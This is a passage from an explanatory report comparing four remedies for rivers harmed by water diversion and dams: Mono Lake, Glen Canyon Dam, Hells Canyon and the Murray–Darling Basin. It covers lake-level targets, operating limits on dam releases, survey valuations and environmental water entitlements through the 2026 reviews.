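The ruling set no lake level. The phrase "whenever feasible" allows a harmful diversion if the public need is great enough, so the doctrine requires the state to take a good into account without fixing how much of it to supply. In 1994 the State Water Board set minimum flows for the streams and a target of 6,392 feet above sea level for the lake, which it expected the lake to reach by 2014.

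The evidence included household surveys. In the 1980s the economist John Loomis asked Californians by post whether they would pay higher water bills so that the city could buy water elsewhere and leave more for the birds. The average answer was $13 a month. Across the state, that came to more than 50 times the $26 million a year it would cost to replace the water. About $3 per household a year would have covered the cost, so the benefit would exceed it even if respondents had greatly exaggerated what they would pay.

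The state then commissioned a more careful survey, in which people viewed pictures of the lake at different levels. It found that a moderately high level was worth more than it cost, but the highest level was not. As at Glen Canyon, surveys could provide much stronger support for making a change than for choosing a particular level. The board also had evidence about birds, stream fish, scenery and dust blowing off the exposed lake bed, so the surveys alone did not determine the target.

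The order reduced the city's diversions by 85%, according to *Mono Basin Update* (2026), a presentation by the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. The lake has risen, but much more slowly than the board expected. FISHBIO's *It needs more water* reports that the lake stands 8 feet above its 1994 level, though the order called for a rise of 17 feet. On 1 April 2026 the lake was at 6,382.75 feet, 9.25 feet below the target, according to the Mono Lake Committee's *April 1 Mono Lake level*. At its average pace since 1994, it would take more than 35 years to reach the target.

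Part of the problem is how the order ties diversions to the lake's level. The city may take nothing if the lake is below 6,377 feet, up to 4,500 acre-feet a year if it is between 6,377 and 6,380, and up to 16,000 if it is between 6,380 and 6,391. Within that last 11-foot band, the limit is the same whether the lake is rising or falling. The Mono Lake Committee, which campaigns for a higher lake, says that the city has taken the maximum every year. A city that wants water has no reason to take less than the limit, just as an optimiser has no reason to supply more than a required minimum. According to the Committee's *2026–2027 Mono Lake level forecast report* (2026), the city planned to take the full 16,000 acre-feet again, which amounts to a third of a foot of lake. Adding the groundwater the city exports brings the loss to about half a foot.

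The two sides disagree about how much the diversions matter. A city water official argued in Sierra Wave's *LADWP Announces Annual Mono Lake Level Reading* that rain, evaporation and runoff largely determine the level. Climate scientists at UCLA built a model for the state to test this and found, James reports in the Los Angeles Times, that the lake would be about 4 feet higher if the city had not used water from its streams. On that estimate, diversions explain a little under half of the shortfall, and without them the lake would still have missed its target by about 5 feet. For its forecast of 2014, the board evidently assumed more water than the streams delivered.

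The UCLA scientists think the lake is unlikely to reach its target under the present rules. California Globe (2026) reports that the city's own model projects it will get there in 22 to 26 years, which would be more than three decades late. In a letter to the board, LADWP (2026) quotes a clause in the city's licences that required a hearing if the lake had not reached 6,391 feet by 28 September 2020. The board discussed the UCLA model at an informational meeting in March 2026 and was still in the early stages of reconsidering the limits.

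### Glen Canyon Dam

The conflict at Glen Canyon Dam, upstream of the Grand Canyon, was mainly about the hours at which operators released water. The dam has supplied about 70% to 80% of its federal project's power over the past two decades, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Post-2026 Environmental Impact Statement Rate Analysis for the Colorado River Storage Project*. From the 1960s to 1991, operators released water when electricity was most valuable, as long as they delivered the required annual volume downstream. The surges eroded beaches, stranded fish and made the river difficult for rafters.

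The Interior Department, which owns the dam, limited the surges in 1991. Congress passed the Grand Canyon Protection Act the following year, and the department adopted permanent limits in 1996.

| River flow below the dam (cubic metres per second) | Before the limits | Under the 1996 limits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 28 in winter, 85 in summer | 142 at night, 227 by day |
| Normal maximum | about 890 | 708 |
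| Largest change in a day | more than 800 | 142 to 227, depending on the month's volume |

The limits leave the year's total release unchanged but, as in Olivares's model, move generation to hours when electricity is worth less. Other power stations then have to meet more of the peak demand. Researchers at Argonne later reconstructed the dam's operations from 1997 to 2005 and estimated an average loss of $26.3 million a year in 1991 dollars, well within the range the government had forecast. The benefits are much harder to estimate, since household surveys have given conflicting results even on whether the public wants gentler releases.

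Steadier flows also could not replace the sand that the dam traps. Since 1996, operators have occasionally released short artificial floods to lift sand from the riverbed and build beaches. Some of this water bypasses the turbines, so it generates no power. The new beaches tend to erode within months, so operators need to repeat the floods.

A 20-year plan adopted in 2016 kept the limits in modified form and allowed further experiments. Environmental groups asked a federal court to overturn the plan but lost in *Save the Colorado v. US Department of the Interior* (2024). In July 2024 the department added releases meant to keep the river too cold for smallmouth bass, an introduced fish that eats the native humpback chub.

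The original limits were not designed to address the bass. As the reservoir falls, the turbines draw water from closer to its sun-warmed surface, and bass breed in warm water. An operator can follow the hourly limits and still release water that is too warm. According to the Bureau of Reclamation (2026), the department agency that runs the dam, the dam's advisory group heard in February 2026 that record warm releases were likely.

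Drought has since turned attention from the timing of releases to their total volume. The winter of 2025–26 brought the lowest snowpack on record, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026). The agency aimed to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet because the dam's turbines cannot run safely much below that level. The Bureau's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) describes cutting the year's releases by 1.5 million acre-feet, to 6 million. The cut helps the chub in one way, since a fuller reservoir releases cooler water, but it leaves less water in the canyon.

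The seven states that share the Colorado River could not agree on long-term rules to replace those that expire at the end of 2026. The Interior Department therefore adopted a framework for 2027 to 2036 in August, with detailed rules only for the first two years (Bureau of Reclamation, *Future Colorado River Operations*, 2026). Federal wildlife officials issued an opinion on the effects on protected species the same month. The environmental limits on hourly flow remain separate from the rules that set how much water the Grand Canyon gets each year.

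### The Murray–Darling Basin

Australia chose a different remedy, giving a public official water to use for the environment. The Murray–Darling Basin covers one seventh of the country and contains more than 30,000 wetlands and 40% of the country's irrigated farm production, according to Wentworth Group's *Blueprint for the next Murray Darling Basin plan* (2026), a proposal by scientists. By the 2000s, state governments had let farms and towns take so much water that a long drought left many wetlands dying. In response, the Water Act of 2007 and the Basin Plan of 2012 limited withdrawals and obtained water for the rivers.

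The Australian government obtained much of its water for rivers and wetlands by buying *entitlements* from farmers. An entitlement is a right to a share of the available water. If officials announce a 60% allocation for a season, the owner of a 100-gigalitre entitlement receives 60 gigalitres. (A gigalitre is a billion litres, or a million cubic metres.) The Commonwealth Environmental Water Holder, a public office, owns these entitlements on the same terms as farmers do, so it receives more water in wet years and less in dry ones. It decides which rivers and wetlands to send the water to. The purchases give wetlands the water rights that they lacked in Shilov and colleagues' version of the Nash product.

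Governments had recovered 2,069 gigalitres of surface water for the environment under the Murray–Darling Basin Plan by 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *The Murray–Darling Basin Plan Evaluation is out* (2025). Together with earlier purchases and savings, this is about 28% of the water that farms, towns and industry used to divert. The Commonwealth Environmental Water Holder's portfolio is worth A$11 billion, but the Water Holder told Shepparton News that it manages only about 6.5% of the Basin's average inflows. It has delivered 93% of the water allocated to it since 2008–09.

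The ecological results are mixed. The 2025 evaluation found that decline had stopped at many sites, but ecosystems across the Basin had not yet made a lasting recovery. The environment department's statement *Independent reports confirm Basin Plan on the right track* (DCCEEW, 2025) credits the plan with more breeding by native fish and waterbirds and with flushing more than 4 million tonnes of salt from the Murray. Scientists at a meeting for the 2026 review were less satisfied with the results for fish. One said some sites had improved, but native fish populations had not shown the Basin-wide rise one might have expected after recovering so much water. Several very wet years in the early 2020s make the plan's contribution harder to judge, because floods would have set off some breeding anyway.

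Extra water cannot remove carp, rebuild riverbanks or open a weir to migrating fish. It may not reach the wetland either, because managers often have to keep flows within the channel to avoid flooding private land, and downstream irrigators may be entitled to pump water that the Water Holder has released for a river. The Water Holder told the review that state rules against such pumping have gaps, and that some lapse when a state suspends its local water plan or lets it expire.

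The first full review of the plan began in 2026 and centred on whether the current extraction limits leave enough water in the rivers. The Australian Academy of Science's *AAS Basin Plan Review Submission* (2026) summarises the initial assessment, which found that 8 surface-water areas and 3 groundwater areas may have unsustainably high limits. The South Australian Government (2026), whose state is at the downstream end of the river, replied that the review had not tested the limits thoroughly enough against the best science and the risks of climate change.

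The Academy worries mainly that inflows will fall while the limits stay fixed. Suppose a river carries 100 units and users take their limit of 40, leaving 60. If the flow drops by a fifth to 80 and users still take 40, only 40 units are left in the river, a third less than before. In a real drought, users' allocations shrink too, which softens the effect, but most of the loss still tends to come from water that nobody owns. Entitlements protect the Water Holder's portion as they protect a farmer's, but the rest of the river's water depends on the limits.

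The Murray–Darling Basin Authority's *2026 Murray–Darling Basin Plan Review* (2026) summarises nearly 2,500 public submissions, which the Authority did not fact-check. Most people agreed that the environment's water should be used well, but they disagreed over whether the environment needs more. Irrigators' groups wanted no further water recovery and more spending on fish passages, river works and land management. Conservation groups and several scientists wanted lower limits on water extraction to allow for a hotter, drier climate.

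Some of the submissions describe losses that the environmental programme's objective can omit. A farmer who sells an entitlement receives the market price, but the shops and contractors who depended on that farm have no part in the sale. The government has a separate fund to help affected towns. Landholders on the lower Gwydir complained that managed environmental flows had repeatedly covered their paddocks for weeks or months and killed crops. Rice growers pointed out that their flooded fields hold about 60% of the country's bitterns, a threatened wetland bird, so buying water from rice farms to help other wetland species might harm bitterns.

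The government was also behind schedule. By March 2026 it had recovered 221.2 of the additional 450 gigalitres it had promised, and it hoped to reach 400 by the end of the year. The plan let states replace 605 gigalitres of recovery with engineering works, on the theory that pumps and regulators can give a wetland the same benefit with less water. States delayed or cancelled some of these projects, so the Authority has to calculate how much water is still missing.

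The Authority is due to publish its final recommendations by the end of 2026. A separate review of the Water Act released an interim report on 5 November, and the final version is due in February 2027. According to conservationists in New England Times' *Basin review names urgent reforms* (2026), the interim report supports stronger accountability for water users and state governments.

### How the repairs compare

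The five cases can show how a particular repair fails, but they don't provide enough evidence to rank the repairs by success. Each repair was tried on a different river, under different laws and weather, and nobody can observe how Mono Lake would have fared with a trustee or the Murray with a target level. UCLA's model comes closest to a comparison because it estimates how the same lake would have behaved under different diversions, but its estimates depend on getting the hydrology right.

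| Repair | What people must know to design it | Effect of a drier climate |
|---|---|---|
| Floor set by a regulator after a court ruling (Mono Lake) | How much water the streams and lake need | The target moves out of reach while permitted diversions continue |
| Operating limit (Glen Canyon) | Which changes in flow do harm | The limit still holds, but the river warms |
| Break-even value (Hells Canyon) | Whether the good is worth more than a threshold | The dam would generate less, which lowers the threshold |
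| Ownership by a trustee (Murray–Darling) | Where each season's water does most good | The trustee receives less, and unowned flows may shrink faster |

At Mono Lake, "floor" describes the minimum stream flows better than the target lake level. The city can leave a set amount of water in a stream, but neither the city nor the board can directly set the lake's level. The binding constraint in practice is the limit on diversions, which the board chose using a forecast that proved too optimistic. An operating limit avoids this problem because the operator controls the flow directly, but it does not guarantee results for the beaches or fish it is meant to protect.

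Ownership is the most flexible of the four approaches because a trustee can use the water to save a wetland one year and a fish migration the next, without asking a regulator to change an order. Buying water instead of taking it is expensive, but it gives sellers less reason to object. However, a trustee's choices are harder for an outsider to check than a gauge reading, and many submissions to the Murray–Darling review asked for clearer evidence of what the water achieves. The Wentworth scientists proposed combining the trustee's discretion with a fixed minimum, by identifying the essential needs of a small set of priority wetlands and giving those needs first claim on the water.

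The repairs also differ in how soon they must be reviewed. Australian law requires a review of the Basin Plan every ten years. The new rules for annual releases from Glen Canyon cover only two years, while the plan for its hourly flows runs for twenty. The Mono Lake order set a date for reconsideration, but six years after that date the board was still at an early stage. Congress put no expiry date on the Hells Canyon ban. This is easier to defend than a permanent rule for a working dam, because a later Congress could still build the dam but could not restore the canyon after flooding it.
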